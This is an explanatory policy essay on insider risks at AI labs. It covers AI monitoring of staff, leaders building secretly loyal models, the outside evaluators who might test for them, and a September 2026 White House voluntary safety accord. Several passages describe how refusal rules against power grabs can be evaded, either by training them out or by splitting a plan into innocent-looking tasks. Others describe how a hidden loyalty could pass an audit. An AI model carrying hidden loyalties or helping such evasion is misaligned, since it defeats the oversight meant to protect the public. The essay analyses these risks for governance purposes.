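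The same technology could also protect employees. Besides filtering out protected messages, a model could alert an investigator only when a file had left the company. If an unusual download had an innocent explanation, the model could find it without any colleague learning that the employee had been under suspicion. Changes to the monitoring model's instructions should need the same two-person approval as changes to the list of people who can access the model weights.

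Forethought also expects AI systems to be able to replace employees who could have checked a lab's leaders by refusing to cooperate. If a chief executive needs only two or three people to build a secretly loyal model instead of 50, whistleblower protection will be less useful because fewer people will know about the project.

One check is to train AI models to refuse to help with power grabs. Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model, Claude, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This could be a strong check if it worked reliably, because a model can refuse in millions of conversations at once and doesn't risk losing a salary. But whoever controls the training can remove the rule or keep a separate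 version of the model that never had it. A leader might also avoid refusals by dividing the plan into tasks that look innocent. The rule is most credible when outsiders can test the version of the model that the company's own leaders use.

### More leaks, or a new master

Every outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another possible leak. If 2,000 employees can already use the model, 20 evaluators add 1% to the number of people a spy could recruit. The risk may increase by more than 1%, because a small nonprofit usually has weaker security than a lab. To reduce the risk, evaluators could work in the lab's building, on its machines, through interfaces that do not let them copy weights. They could also accept the same controls as staff, provided the lab did not read their communications with each other or with regulators.

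Some information should still stay with very few people. An evaluator does not need to know exactly how agents broke into a company to confirm that the lab has fixed the problem. The case for outside access is strongest for facts about who can do what, such as the list of exemptions from logging, which have little value to a competitor.

A deeper objection is that government oversight may only move power from the company to the state. A regulator that receives confidential reports on a lab's insider defences learns where they are weakest, which would help an official who wanted to misuse the lab's models. A president could use an inquiry to punish a lab that refused him something. Under the proposed federal law, employees who suspect the government of misusing a model may also find that the officials to whom they can safely report work for the people they suspect.

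California's law gives some protection against this because its attorney general answers to the state's voters and the president cannot dismiss him. However, he probably could not examine classified work, and the exclusion for lawful federal activity might end the case anyway. Congressional committees can include members from the opposition party, and the EU's AI Office is outside American politics. None of these is reliable on its own, but a leader would find it much harder to control all of them than just one, so a good law would let employees choose between several recipients. The drawback is that more offices would hold sensitive information and have to protect it.

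Reports on insider controls should also leave out the names of employees under suspicion, because a regulator can judge whether a lab monitors its leaders without learning which engineers have debts or relatives abroad.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments over new law. On 29 September 2026, Trump published an accord on AI safety signed by the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has four parts, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

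- internal controls that track models' capabilities and alignment and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an outside auditor to check that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that he announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January as well. There is no deadline for completing the audits, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor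 model safety’*. LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is also unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The accord includes very few of the measures that would restrain leaders. As Deutscher describes them, its four commitments concern the behaviour of models and do not mention whistleblowers, exit contracts, the monitoring of staff or executives' access to weights. A company could fulfil all four and still read the complaints its employees send to Congress.

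The auditors could help, since they might look for hidden loyalties when they examine a model's alignment. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and can presumably replace one who is too critical. The agreement also defines the auditors' job narrowly. They are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A model would pass that test if its designers had secretly made it loyal to themselves.

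The board committees might be more useful because they could ask about anything, including who is exempt from logging. Their independence will vary by company. At Anthropic, the committee could include directors elected by the trust, while at Meta its members would owe their seats largely to Zuckerberg, who signed the accord.

The accord also does little to address the worry about moving power to the state. It is overseen by Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, whom the president can dismiss at will. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. The donation does not show that either side asked for anything improper, but a task force with these ties is a poor place to report that a company's leaders and the White House are misusing AI together.

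The companies have not yet published the minimum standards due in January. Those standards could include a rule that no executive can open model weights alone or without a record, and the accord already provides an auditor and a board committee to check compliance.
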